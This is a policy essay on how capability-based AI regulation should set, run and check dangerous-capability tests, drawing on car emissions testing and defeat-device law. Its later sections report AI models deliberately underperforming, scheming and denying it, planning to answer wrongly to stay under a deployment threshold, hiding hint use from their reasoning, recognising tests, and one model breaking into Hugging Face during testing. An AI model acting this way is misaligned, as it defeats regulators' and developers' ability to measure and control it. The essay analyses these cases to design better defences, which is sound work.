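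OpenAI's version in its *Frontier Governance Framework* is slightly looser. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" the report every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The Code's exception also requires that the model's affordances, including the tools and computation available to it, have not changed. A model with unchanged parameters and a much better scaffold could therefore go without an update under OpenAI's wording.

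Retesting protects people only if the developer can still act on the result. A company can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model's parameters once the public can download them. Before a developer releases parameters publicly, the tester should use the budget that the actor will probably have some years later, because the developer won't be able to apply the safeguards after the release.

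### A trigger relative to another model

The Code also contains a capability trigger with no fixed number. Under Appendix 2.2, a signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, separately for each type of risk. The comparison of scores amounts to this:

the exemption is unavailable if sᵢ(new) > sᵢ(reference) + ε on any relevant benchmark i

where ε is a negligible margin of error, though the Code also lets signatories disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

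A signatory with a qualifying model can skip outside evaluation before release and does not have to give independent evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates. The exemption therefore removes some of the checks most likely to reveal that the comparison was mistaken.

One advantage of a relative trigger is that some errors cancel out. If a mediocre scaffold lowers both models' scores by ten points, the comparison is still right. This works only if the tester uses the same conditions for both models and both lose about the same amount. For example, two models could each solve 40% of tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, but with 50 million the older one could solve 45% and the newer one 60%. A lightweight benchmark run at the smaller budget would show them as equal.

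Two models with the same total score can also have different abilities. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A new model could fail twenty easy tasks that its predecessor passed, pass twenty dangerous ones that its predecessor failed, and still get the same score.

The choice of reference also matters, even if no one tries to manipulate it. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without going through the Code's full assessment, if the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. A drafter who wants to keep this kind of exemption should require that both models use the same scaffold and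 run up to the misuse actor's budget, and that the tester compares them task by task. The new model would then lose the exemption if it reliably solved any dangerous task that the reference could not.

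## Who sets and certifies the test conditions

The draft clause relies on an independent tester and a public authority but doesn't specify who chooses or pays the tester. This could make the rest of the clause ineffective, because an envelope lets the tester decide how long to keep looking for a better scaffold, and a tester who hopes for another contract from the same developer has a reason to stop early.

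Applying a capability trigger involves four jobs:

- writing the conditions, such as the reference scaffold and the minimum token budget
- running the test
- checking the run, by reading the records or repeating part of it
- deciding whether the developer's duties apply

One organisation can hold several of these jobs, but some combinations create problems. If the tester also writes the conditions, it can make them easier, so it never has to break them. A tester will probably also repeat its own mistakes when it checks its own work.

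### European type approval

EU lawmakers wrote the test procedure for cars, and national authorities applied it. A manufacturer could apply for type approval in any member state. It chose and paid a *technical service*, usually a commercial testing firm, which the authority had designated to run the tests or watch the manufacturer run them. The authority then issued the approval, which every other member state had to accept.

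This saved much duplicated work, and the testing firms had laboratories and engineers that many governments lacked. But manufacturers could choose both the country that approved a car and the firm that tested it. A firm that interpreted the test allowances strictly could lose customers to a more lenient one. A national approval authority could lose fees in the same way, while most of the exhaust from a car it approved too easily would be emitted in other countries.

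Only the authority that had issued an approval could withdraw it. Other countries could at most refuse, for six months, to register a model that was dangerous or heavily polluting. In 2016 Germany's motor authority, the KBA, reported that some Fiat Chrysler diesels cut back their exhaust treatment after about 22 minutes, while the laboratory test lasted just under 20 minutes. Italy had approved the cars and didn't accept that they broke the rules. Germany had to ask the European Commission to mediate, and in May 2017 the Commission opened legal proceedings against Italy.

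Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, strengthened vehicle checks. Each country must now test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year, with a minimum of five. Countries that run more than five tests must devote at least a fifth of them to emissions. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU, and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle. It also assesses how the national authorities work.

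The reform did less to change who runs the tests. The Commission proposed in 2016 to end the direct financial link between manufacturers and technical services, but manufacturers still choose and pay these services.

It is hard to tell how well the reform has worked. Diesel NOx had already fallen by 2020 because of the on-road test, so the new checks did not cause that drop. The reform also requires few checks. A country with 2.8 million new registrations has to test 70 vehicles a year, only 14 of them for emissions. The gap between official and real CO2 emissions has kept growing slowly, but much of that growth may come from the test procedure, which better inspectors wouldn't change.

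A German case suggests that scrutiny alone doesn't make an authority strict. After the Volkswagen scandal, the KBA approved a software update for the affected cars. The update ran one of the main NOx controls fully only between 15 and 33 °C. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software can't lawfully weaken emissions controls in this way for most of the year, and in 2023 a German court found the KBA's approval unlawful in a case brought by an environmental group. The approval predates the 2018 reform, but the case supports giving outsiders a right to challenge individual approvals, which three European cities lacked when they challenged the conformity factors.

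### American self-testing with official retests

American carmakers run most of the certification tests on their own cars and send the results to the EPA, which issues the certificate. People often call this self-certification. The EPA repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory, including about 15 to 20% of the fuel economy tests, according to the US government's fuel economy website. Carmakers also have to test cars that customers have been driving. The fees they pay towards the programme go to the government, so the EPA doesn't lose business by being strict.

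Retests have caught carmakers making the kind of choices about test conditions that an AI developer could make. EPA audits found that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the fuel economy of many models, partly because of how they ran coast-down tests. The EPA alleged that the companies had picked favourable results instead of averaging a large number of runs. In 2014 they agreed to pay a $100 million penalty and give up emissions credits worth more than $200 million. European manufacturers had used similar freedom in their coast-down tests for years with little risk of a penalty. But the EPA's retests also ran on rollers, so they missed Volkswagen's software.

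### Who tests AI models now

With some exceptions, the EU's Code of Practice requires a signatory to involve independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must get adequate access to the model, information, time, computation and engineering support. Access can include the model's internal activity and written reasoning where appropriate. Under Appendix 3.5, the signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission.

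Appendix 3.5 exempts models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference. It also exempts a signatory that looks early for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory using this second exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exemption is understandable, since few people can do this work. But a developer could offer little money, a short testing period and no right to publish, then report that nobody suitable had applied. A drafter could prevent this by requiring the call to state those terms and letting the regulator appoint someone if the search fails. The Commission already has the power to evaluate models itself or through independent experts, so it could do the job that the EPA's laboratory does for cars.

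California's SB 53 requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a system in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that California needs a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Without one, the state can check whether a developer has published its test conditions but will struggle to determine whether better conditions would have changed the result.

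The US federal government relies on voluntary promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. By then they are also to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

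The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The order of the dates is also awkward, because the auditors will arrive a month before companies must have the standards that an auditor would normally check.

The Commerce Department has its own AI centre, which could supply more independent testing, but its position is now in doubt. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A political office could press testers to clear a favoured company's model or hold up a rival's. Testers could do either without falsifying a result, since their choices can move a score by tens of points. Publishing the conditions before the test would make such pressure easier to spot.

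### The bills before Congress

In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies" and for mandatory, independent audits. Three federal proposals would partly meet these requests, as would a weaker draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The table shows who would do which job under each. The details for MONITOR and SAFE AI come from Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*, and those for Anthropic's draft from Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

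| Proposal | Who fixes the conditions | Who tests or assesses | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (July text) | Each verifier proposes its methods, and a Commerce official approves them | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| MONITOR | A Commerce regulator sets up the evaluation regime | Private verifiers | The government, by refusing approval |
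| SAFE AI (draft) | The government sets safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | The evaluators, with no government standards for their work | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes in the most detail how private verification would work. It requires each company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an "independent verification organization". This organization reports at least every six months on whether the company is controlling catastrophic risk.

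To get a licence, a verifier submits the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and explains how it will keep them up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce can grant the licence only if every element of this plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete, or if models that the verifier has passed prove unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

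Several of these provisions would be worth copying. The verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't ask for changes before the government sees it. The report must describe any material limit on the verifier's access. If new information invalidates an earlier finding, the verifier must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment to reproduce a result, which is close to the EPA's practice.

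The July text doesn't itself fix any elicitation conditions. Two licensed verifiers could hold approved plans with very different token budgets, and a developer could hire the one with the smaller budget, as carmakers could shop among technical services. The Under Secretary has to issue minimum requirements for assessments and could prevent this by including a common envelope of test conditions. The standard of success, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, is also vague. A verifier would have to judge benefits as well as dangers, and two honest verifiers could disagree completely.

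The bill could also miss capable models. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised FRONTIER. According to Hashim and colleagues, it remains the least prescriptive of the three federal bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, but the July version of FRONTIER would have displaced much of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office shows.

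Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. The bill uses private verifiers, but no advanced model could go on sale without government approval. This is closer to type approval than the other proposals are. An inconclusive test would delay a release under MONITOR, while under FRONTIER the release would go ahead unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

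SAFE AI goes furthest in separating the tester from the developer. Rep. Sara Jacobs gave her reason for the bill in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself". Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. This timing matters because a model can do harm before its public release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during testing. The main drawback is that, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

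The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI centre require companies to specify and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. A limit on growth is unusually sensitive to test conditions because it depends on the difference between two scores. Suppose a company's best model scores 40% in January and its successor scores 50% in July, after testers have switched to a better scaffold. If the January model scores 46% with the new scaffold, the new model accounts for only four of the ten points of growth. The centre would need to keep old models available and retest them whenever the conditions changed. Since companies would specify the bounds, the centre should also approve the test used for each one. Otherwise a company could choose a benchmark on which its models improve slowly.

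Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, leaves the evaluators almost unsupervised. They would need no licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price", as quoted by Hashim. European carmakers could choose among testing firms, which created much the same incentive. Anthropic's head of federal affairs says the company will revise the wording on state laws and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

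The draft also gives the final decision to a court, which would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Worries about White House influence over the Commerce Department's AI centre give some reason for this, but a judge would have to settle a dispute about scaffolds and token budgets while the model stayed on the market. The July version of FRONTIER handles this better by letting the Secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, and the developer can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order.

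### Government, private or in-house testers

Government testers don't depend on developers for their income, can see classified information about attackers, and can test every company's models in the same way. The usual objection is that governments lack the staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for official assessment is only as strong as the Commerce Department centre's capacity to keep up with new releases. It adds that there are only about five frontier developers, so government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch.

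The capacity objection is weaker for AI than for cars because there are fewer companies to test. The tokens for a cyber test often cost a few thousand dollars, so the scarce resource is people who can tune a scaffold and read transcripts. If a government team of 100 cost $50 million a year, including computing, and five developers split the bill, each would pay $10 million. A company that meets FRONTIER's spending threshold spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so its share would be at most about 0.3% of that spending. Hiring 100 suitable people on government salaries would be harder than raising the money.

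Licensed private testers can pay market salaries and specialise. Fathom, an organisation that advocates this model, argues that competing testers will keep improving their methods and that the government can revoke a tester's licence when its work fails in practice. The argument has some force, because a rule that required one method would soon go out of date.

But revoking a verifier's licence works only if someone discovers its failures. When a car passes a lax test, its exhaust readings and fuel use provide evidence of the problem, but a lax test of a model may go unnoticed until somebody misuses the model. FRONTIER's July text also makes licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so losing the licence is the main penalty they face. The government would therefore have to repeat some of their tests before anything went wrong.

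The bigger problem is that the tested company pays the tester, and an experiment on industrial pollution provides good evidence of this. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Normally, the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories went on to pollute less.

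The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. An AI evaluation also leaves more room for judgement than a chimney reading, which probably makes the temptation stronger. FRONTIER only partly follows this model. It bars a developer from making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor, who knows that a harsh report could lose them the next contract. For licensed verifiers, the July text leaves the rules on conflicts of interest largely to the Under Secretary.

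The remaining option is for developers to run the tests themselves under audit, as American carmakers do. They have the computing power, the best knowledge of the model and often the best scaffold. They can also test throughout development, when an outside team might not know the model exists. But developers have a conflict of interest, which an audit doesn't always remove. FRONTIER's annual compliance audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework. If the framework limits the test to one attempt and 64,000 tokens, the company can pass the audit with a test that misses most of what someone misusing the model could do.

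Official retests would help more, but retesting only a random sample suits cars better than dangerous models. If an authority repeats a random 20% of tests and a developer runs weak tests on six models in a row, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. That is a reasonable deterrent for a carmaker. But the first of those six models still has an 80% chance of reaching users without a retest, and one model may be enough for catastrophic misuse. The authority should therefore repeat the test for every model that scores near the threshold and use random checks for the rest.

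### Access and what testers can do with it

Outside testers can have access to a model and still learn very little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to get useful results now that key AI companies have promised outside evaluators access.

A low rate limit is enough to spoil a test. Trying 100 tasks once each, with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, uses up to 5 billion tokens. At a cap of 100,000 tokens a minute, that takes about 35 days. A tester with only a week would have to cut the token budget or drop most of the tasks. The developer could still truthfully say that independent experts had tested the model and found nothing alarming.

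Testers also need the right kind of access. For a trigger about theft, access to the public version isn't enough. A tester who can't keep transcripts can't show anyone else that a software fault caused failures in a test. And if the developer can veto publication, the public may hear only about the reassuring results.

Companies' worry about their secrets is legitimate. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the auditing and data-sharing rules in FRONTIER's predecessor could put trade secrets at risk. Testers can work on the company's premises and leave confidential material there, as FRONTIER allows. But security restrictions shouldn't reduce the token budget or the number of attempts, since neither reveals how the company built the model.

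FRONTIER's requirement to report limits on access is a good start, but a capability trigger should also attach a consequence to those limits. If the developer doesn't provide the access that the envelope assumes, the authority should treat the test as unfinished and make the developer wait. A slow connection would then delay the developer instead of lowering the score.

### Dividing the jobs

The public authority should set the test conditions for rules triggered by a model's capability for catastrophic misuse. Developers and outside researchers can propose changes, and security agencies can advise on how much money and skill the test should assume a malicious user has. The authority should publish the conditions and its reasons for them, keeping only the dangerous tasks secret. If each tester set its own conditions, developers could choose the tester with the easiest test, even if every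 tester were honest.

Government staff or licensed firms can run the test. If the authority uses firms, it should assign them to developers and pay them from a central pool, as the Gujarat researchers did. A levy on all the companies covered should fund the pool. The developer should still run its own tests and hand over its best scaffold, since the highest score counts.

A different team should check the run. The team needs the records described in the draft clause, the right to repeat any part of the test, and access to the model for as long as the developer sells it. Independent researchers should be able to submit evidence that a model does better than its official score, and the authority should have to respond.

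The authority should make the final decision, and the White House shouldn't be able to dismiss its head easily. It should give written reasons, and both the developer and affected outsiders should be able to appeal. The safeguards should stay in place while a developer appeals, because a few months of unnecessary security does much less harm than a few months of public access to a dangerous model.

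## Preventing developers and models from gaming the test

An independent tester still relies on the developer to provide the right model and on the model to genuinely attempt the tasks. Either can distort the score, and the direction of the error depends on what the score is used for. A developer benefits from high scores when selling a product, but from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities because these can exempt it from regulatory duties.

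| | Score too low | Score too high |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Elicits weakly, or submits a version that is worse at the tested tasks than the one it sells or uses | Submits a version tuned for the test, or trains on the test questions |
| Model | Deliberately underperforms | Behaves better than usual because it recognises the test |

The main worry with a capability trigger is scores that are too low, but a developer may also want a high score for its advertising. If a company advertises 70% on a hacking benchmark and reports 45% on a similar official test, the authority should ask it to explain the difference.

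The best-known special version of a model was meant to get a high score. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that in April 2025 Meta submitted "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a website that ranks chat models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. It briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different version of Llama-4 Maverick to the public. LMArena said Meta's reading of its submission policy hadn't matched its expectations, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised the policy. Outsiders could find the discrepancy because both the ranking and the released model were public. They wouldn't see the score or the tasks in a confidential safety test, so the authority itself has to check that the tested model is the one in use.

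### When carmakers wanted higher figures

When the WLTP replaced the NEDC, carmakers, who had spent years lowering their official CO2 figures, gained a reason to raise some of them. They still needed low NEDC figures to meet the 2021 target of 95 g/km. But the Commission had proposed to set the 2025 and 2030 targets as cuts of 15% and 30% from the 2021 WLTP level, so high WLTP figures would make those targets easier to meet.

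The Commission's Joint Research Centre examined 114 sets of test data and found that manufacturers had declared WLTP values averaging 4.5% above the measured values, according to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*. Under the NEDC, declared values had typically been about 4% below those measured. There was also some evidence that manufacturers had set up the cars to emit more in the WLTP test. Transport & Environment reported that they had switched off stop-start and begun tests with depleted batteries.

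Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* gives the example of a car that would emit 100 g/km in a proper test. The set-up adds 5% and the declaration adds 4.5%, bringing the figure to about 110. A 15% cut from 110 gives a target of 93.5 g/km, which is only 6.5% below what the car really emits, so more than half of the intended reduction is lost.

Manufacturers denied any trickery. They also had a reason not to inflate their figures, because buyers pay more tax on a car with higher official emissions. Transport & Environment inferred that the companies had colluded to avoid undercutting one another, but the differences in the data don't establish that.

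The EU corrected the baseline for its later CO2 targets before it took effect. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* (2018) required manufacturers to report measured CO2 values for all new cars registered in 2020. Manufacturers had to keep technologies that affect CO2 and normally operate during a test switched on in both the old and new tests, and had to use the same driving mode in both for cars with automatic gearboxes. If a manufacturer missed the reporting deadline, the Commission would generally apply the measured value of the lowest-emitting version to every car in the same family. The EU's CO2 regulation (European Union, 2025, consolidated text) calculates the baseline from measured values, so inflated declarations no longer weaken the later targets.

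The Code of Practice's "similarly safe" exemption creates the same incentives, because a signatory benefits when its old reference model scores high and its new model scores low. Suppose the old model would score 40% and the new one 46% in equally thorough tests. If the developer tests the old model with an excellent scaffold and the new model with an ordinary one, both might score 46%. This may happen without the developer arranging it, since it probably advertised the old model's best score at launch.

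The EU's fixes would work here too. The tester should measure both models again with the same features switched on, and the developer should lose the exemption if it can't supply the old model for testing. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow needs the same protection, because an inflated starting score leaves more room for growth.

### What the law counts as a defeat device

An inspector can find a weak scaffold or an inflated declaration in the test records, but a defeat device is harder to find because it is part of the product. *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) compares the U.S. and EU legal definitions and finds only immaterial differences. Under both, the device senses something such as temperature or speed, uses that reading to adjust the emissions controls, and makes them less effective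 in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use.

A defeat device doesn't have to recognise a test, and the definition doesn't mention an intent to cheat. A switch that weakens emission controls in cold weather can qualify.

Both laws exempt a device that protects the engine against damage or accident, works only while the engine is starting, or operates in conditions the official test substantially covers. American law adds an exception for emergency vehicles, so that an ambulance doesn't lose power because its exhaust filter is overloaded.

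The two systems differed more in what manufacturers had to disclose. In the United States, an applicant must list every *auxiliary emission control device*, meaning any feature that adjusts the emissions controls in response to something it senses. The applicant must also say what each device senses and controls, justify any that weakens the emissions controls, and explain why it isn't a defeat device. If the EPA investigates a design, the manufacturer must show that the design doesn't weaken the controls unnecessarily, according to the rule as reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher.

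In March 2016, when Muncrief and colleagues were writing, the EU had no comparable procedure for disclosing these devices or applying for an exception. Later that year, it added a requirement to document them.

Volkswagen made use of the vaguer EU rules. Its representatives told a British parliamentary committee that EU law didn't require companies to declare software or forbid a car to recognise a test. They also argued that exhaust gas recirculation, which sends some exhaust back through the engine, wasn't part of the emissions control system. Most diesels of that generation relied on recirculation to control NOx, so under this reading the ban on defeat devices would have covered little.

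The EU's Court of Justice rejected that reading in December 2020. It was answering questions from a French criminal case in which prosecutors alleged that a manufacturer had deceived its customers, according to Sidley's *European Court of Justice ruling on defeat devices in diesel vehicles* (2021). The court held that the ban covers both software and exhaust gas recirculation, and that "normal use" means real driving in the EU. In a related case, the court confirmed that a device that systematically improves approval results can't use the engine exception, even if it also helps prevent ageing or clogging.

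In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the exception further. The case concerned the software update that Germany's KBA had approved for Volkswagen's cars. The update cleaned the exhaust fully only within a limited temperature range and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. The seller argued that every maker of such diesels used a similar temperature window.

The court still found it to be a defeat device. The exception for protecting the engine applies only if the device prevents an immediate risk of damage or accident that would make the car dangerous to drive, and no other technical solution, even a more expensive one, was available at the time of approval. A device that operates for most of the year can't qualify, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

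Euro 7, a European Union regulation, defines a "manipulation device" as any element of design that makes a car appear compliant in a test when it doesn't comply on the road, or that manipulates data on fuel use, electric range or battery durability. Because the definition depends on the result, an investigator doesn't have to work out what the device senses before calling it unlawful.

### Applying the definition to AI

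Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, proposes to apply the concept to AI models. A model contains a defeat device if it meets three conditions:

1. Some property of the input, π, is more or less common in tests than in use.
2. The model's output differs systematically depending on π, and neither the model nor its operator has declared this.
3. The difference helps the model pass: E_test[φ] − E_use[φ] ≥ Δ > 0, where φ is the test's stated pass criterion, E is an average and Δ is the smallest gap that counts.

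For a capability trigger, passing means scoring below the threshold. If the trigger is 50%, a model that scores 35% in the test but 60% in use passes only in the test. Using the raw score as φ would give a negative gap (35 − 60 = −25 points) and fail to detect the problem.

Ferrara's formal definition is too broad because it covers some ordinary weaknesses. Suppose a model is tested in English, but many users write in Swahili, and the model is worse in Swahili. All three conditions hold: the answers depend on the language, which differs between test and use; nobody has declared it; and the test result is better. Ferrara wants to exclude incidental differences, but the formula excludes them only if no property of the input explains the change. Vehicle emissions law handles such cases better because it lets the manufacturer justify the feature.

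Ferrara's definition is also too narrow because it requires concealment. The German authority had reviewed Volkswagen's temperature window, so the company could say it had disclosed the window. The definition would then not cover the device, although the court found that EU law prohibits it. An AI rule should require disclosure without making it a complete defence.

Ferrara's definition includes gaps that nobody intended, because training can produce one by itself. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. To keep out fast copiers, the researchers checked the copying rate in certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time.

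Ferrara classifies 19 of 30 published AI cases as ones where the mechanism emerged without anyone deliberately installing it. Ferrara chose the cases to fill a grid with at most two per cell, so the proportion doesn't estimate how common such cases are. The main experiments are also open to dispute. In one, researchers told the model how its training would work, and the results changed considerably when they reworded the prompt.

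Whether anyone intended the gap should affect the punishment but not the safeguards. If a model can help attack a hospital, patients are in the same danger whether an engineer hid that ability or it became hidden during training. The authority should be able to cancel a misleading result and apply the safeguards without proving intent. It should reserve heavy fines for developers that knew about the gap or skipped required checks. Drafters should also avoid the phrase "element of design", because a developer could argue that nobody designed the behaviour. "Any feature or learned behaviour of the model" would prevent that argument. Ferrara leaves liability for emergent devices to later legal work.

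### How much a low score proves

Ferrara cites a 2024 study by van der Weij and colleagues, who showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general ability. The models were told to do this, so the study shows that a developer could arrange such a result, not that models do it unprompted. In tests by Apollo Research the same year, five of six models schemed in at least one of six scenarios, in some cases by underperforming on mathematics questions to avoid losing capabilities. OpenAI's o1 kept denying what it had done through about seven rounds of questions, so asking a model whether it underperformed on purpose isn't a reliable check.

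Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case that closely resembles a capability trigger. Claude 3.7 was taking a biology test that included documents stating that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, the model planned to give some wrong answers to stay under a 50% threshold. It submitted the correct answers, and so received an accurate score, only because it then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics.

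Reading a model's reasoning exposed the plan in that case, but it won't always. In training experiments that Ferrara cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints to cheat in more than 99% of trials but mentioned them in its written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably better at this. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily lead a model to underperform, since most benchmark questions look like tests and models normally try to answer them.

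Even a modest chance of sandbagging makes a low score much less reassuring. Suppose a regulator initially gives a model a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a harmless model always scores below the threshold. If a dangerous model scores below it 5% of the time without sandbagging, a low score reduces the probability of danger to 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%. If there is also a 20% chance that a dangerous model would successfully sandbag, it would score low 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24% of the time, and the probability of danger after a low score would be 0.24 / 1.24, or about 19%.

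Adding more tasks of the same kind helps very little. It can bring the 5% error close to zero, but the probability of danger stays at 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%. To lower it further, the tester has to reduce the chance of undetected sandbagging. A high score can't result from sandbagging, though the model may have seen the answers in training.

### Defences and their limits

Varying the test makes it harder to prepare for. The on-road test for cars specified ranges of driving conditions instead of an exact schedule, so manufacturers had to fit NOx controls that worked under more conditions. For AI, Ferrara proposes changing one aspect of the test at a time, such as the format or the apparent identity of the user, while keeping the task the same. If only one of these changes sharply affects the score, the model may be responding to that aspect.

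Ferrara has not yet tried this method, but cites work by Chaudhary in which optimised surrounding text lowered some models' benchmark scores by up to 94 percentage points. Context can therefore hide nearly all of an ability. But the defence is unlikely to work permanently. Antivirus companies set up decoy computers to catch viruses, and Kovařík and colleagues describe the arms race that followed when viruses began to distinguish decoys from real targets.

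A *test by a second party* can expose a developer's favourable choices, as the EPA's retests did with Hyundai and Kia. Such checks need regular attention. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found insufficient assurance that manufacturers' declared CO2 values were correct, and noted that nobody had used the results of pollutant tests to identify suspicious CO2 values. In AI, a second tester should sometimes obtain the model as an ordinary customer, as the West Virginia researchers did when they rented cars. If that model does much better on harmless tasks than the official copy, the developer may have submitted a weaker version. This comparison won't expose a model that recognises both tests, just as Volkswagen's cars passed in California's official laboratory because they recognised the test.

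The most direct check is to compare test scores with performance in use. Fuel meters in cars recorded the gap between the two, and manufacturers could not hide it by preparing cars specially for the laboratory. A developer's logs could allow a similar comparison for AI. If a model fails official exercises in finding software flaws but regularly finds similar flaws for paying customers, the test has understated its capability.

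Every car burns fuel on every trip, but few people ever ask a model for help with a weapon, so a model's usage logs may contain no examples of the ability that matters. No logs exist for an open model running on someone else's computer, and most logs for other models come only after release. The authority should therefore also examine how the developer's own staff used the model in the weeks before release.

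*Fine-tuning* can help a tester detect an ability that a model's score doesn't reflect. The tester trains the model on a small number of correct solutions and sees how quickly its score rises. Suppose a hundred examples raise the suspect model's score from 20% to 60%, but raise the score of a model known to lack the ability only from 20% to 25%. The first model probably had the ability already. The second model is needed as a control because fine-tuning can also teach a new ability. Car testing has no close equivalent to this method, because an engine can't be trained.

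Some evidence suggests that changing a model's internals can reveal hidden behaviour. Ferrara reports that Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently in evaluations, then reversed this by adjusting its internal activity. But another study found that hidden behaviour survived later safety training, and that training against it could make it harder to detect. If fine-tuning doesn't raise the score, that is helpful evidence that the ability is absent, but not proof.

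A *disclosure duty* helps the authority because a failure to disclose is easier to prove than cheating. When the EPA accused Volkswagen over its larger diesel engines, the company at first denied that the software was a defeat device but admitted that it hadn't followed the notification procedure. An AI developer should have to list whatever makes its product respond differently in different contexts: filters, hidden instructions, rules that send some requests to another model, and training to refuse certain subjects. For each, it should state the purpose and whether the tester can switch it off. The list should also cover differences between the submitted and released versions, as the Llama case shows. Disclosure can't reveal behaviour that the developer hasn't noticed.

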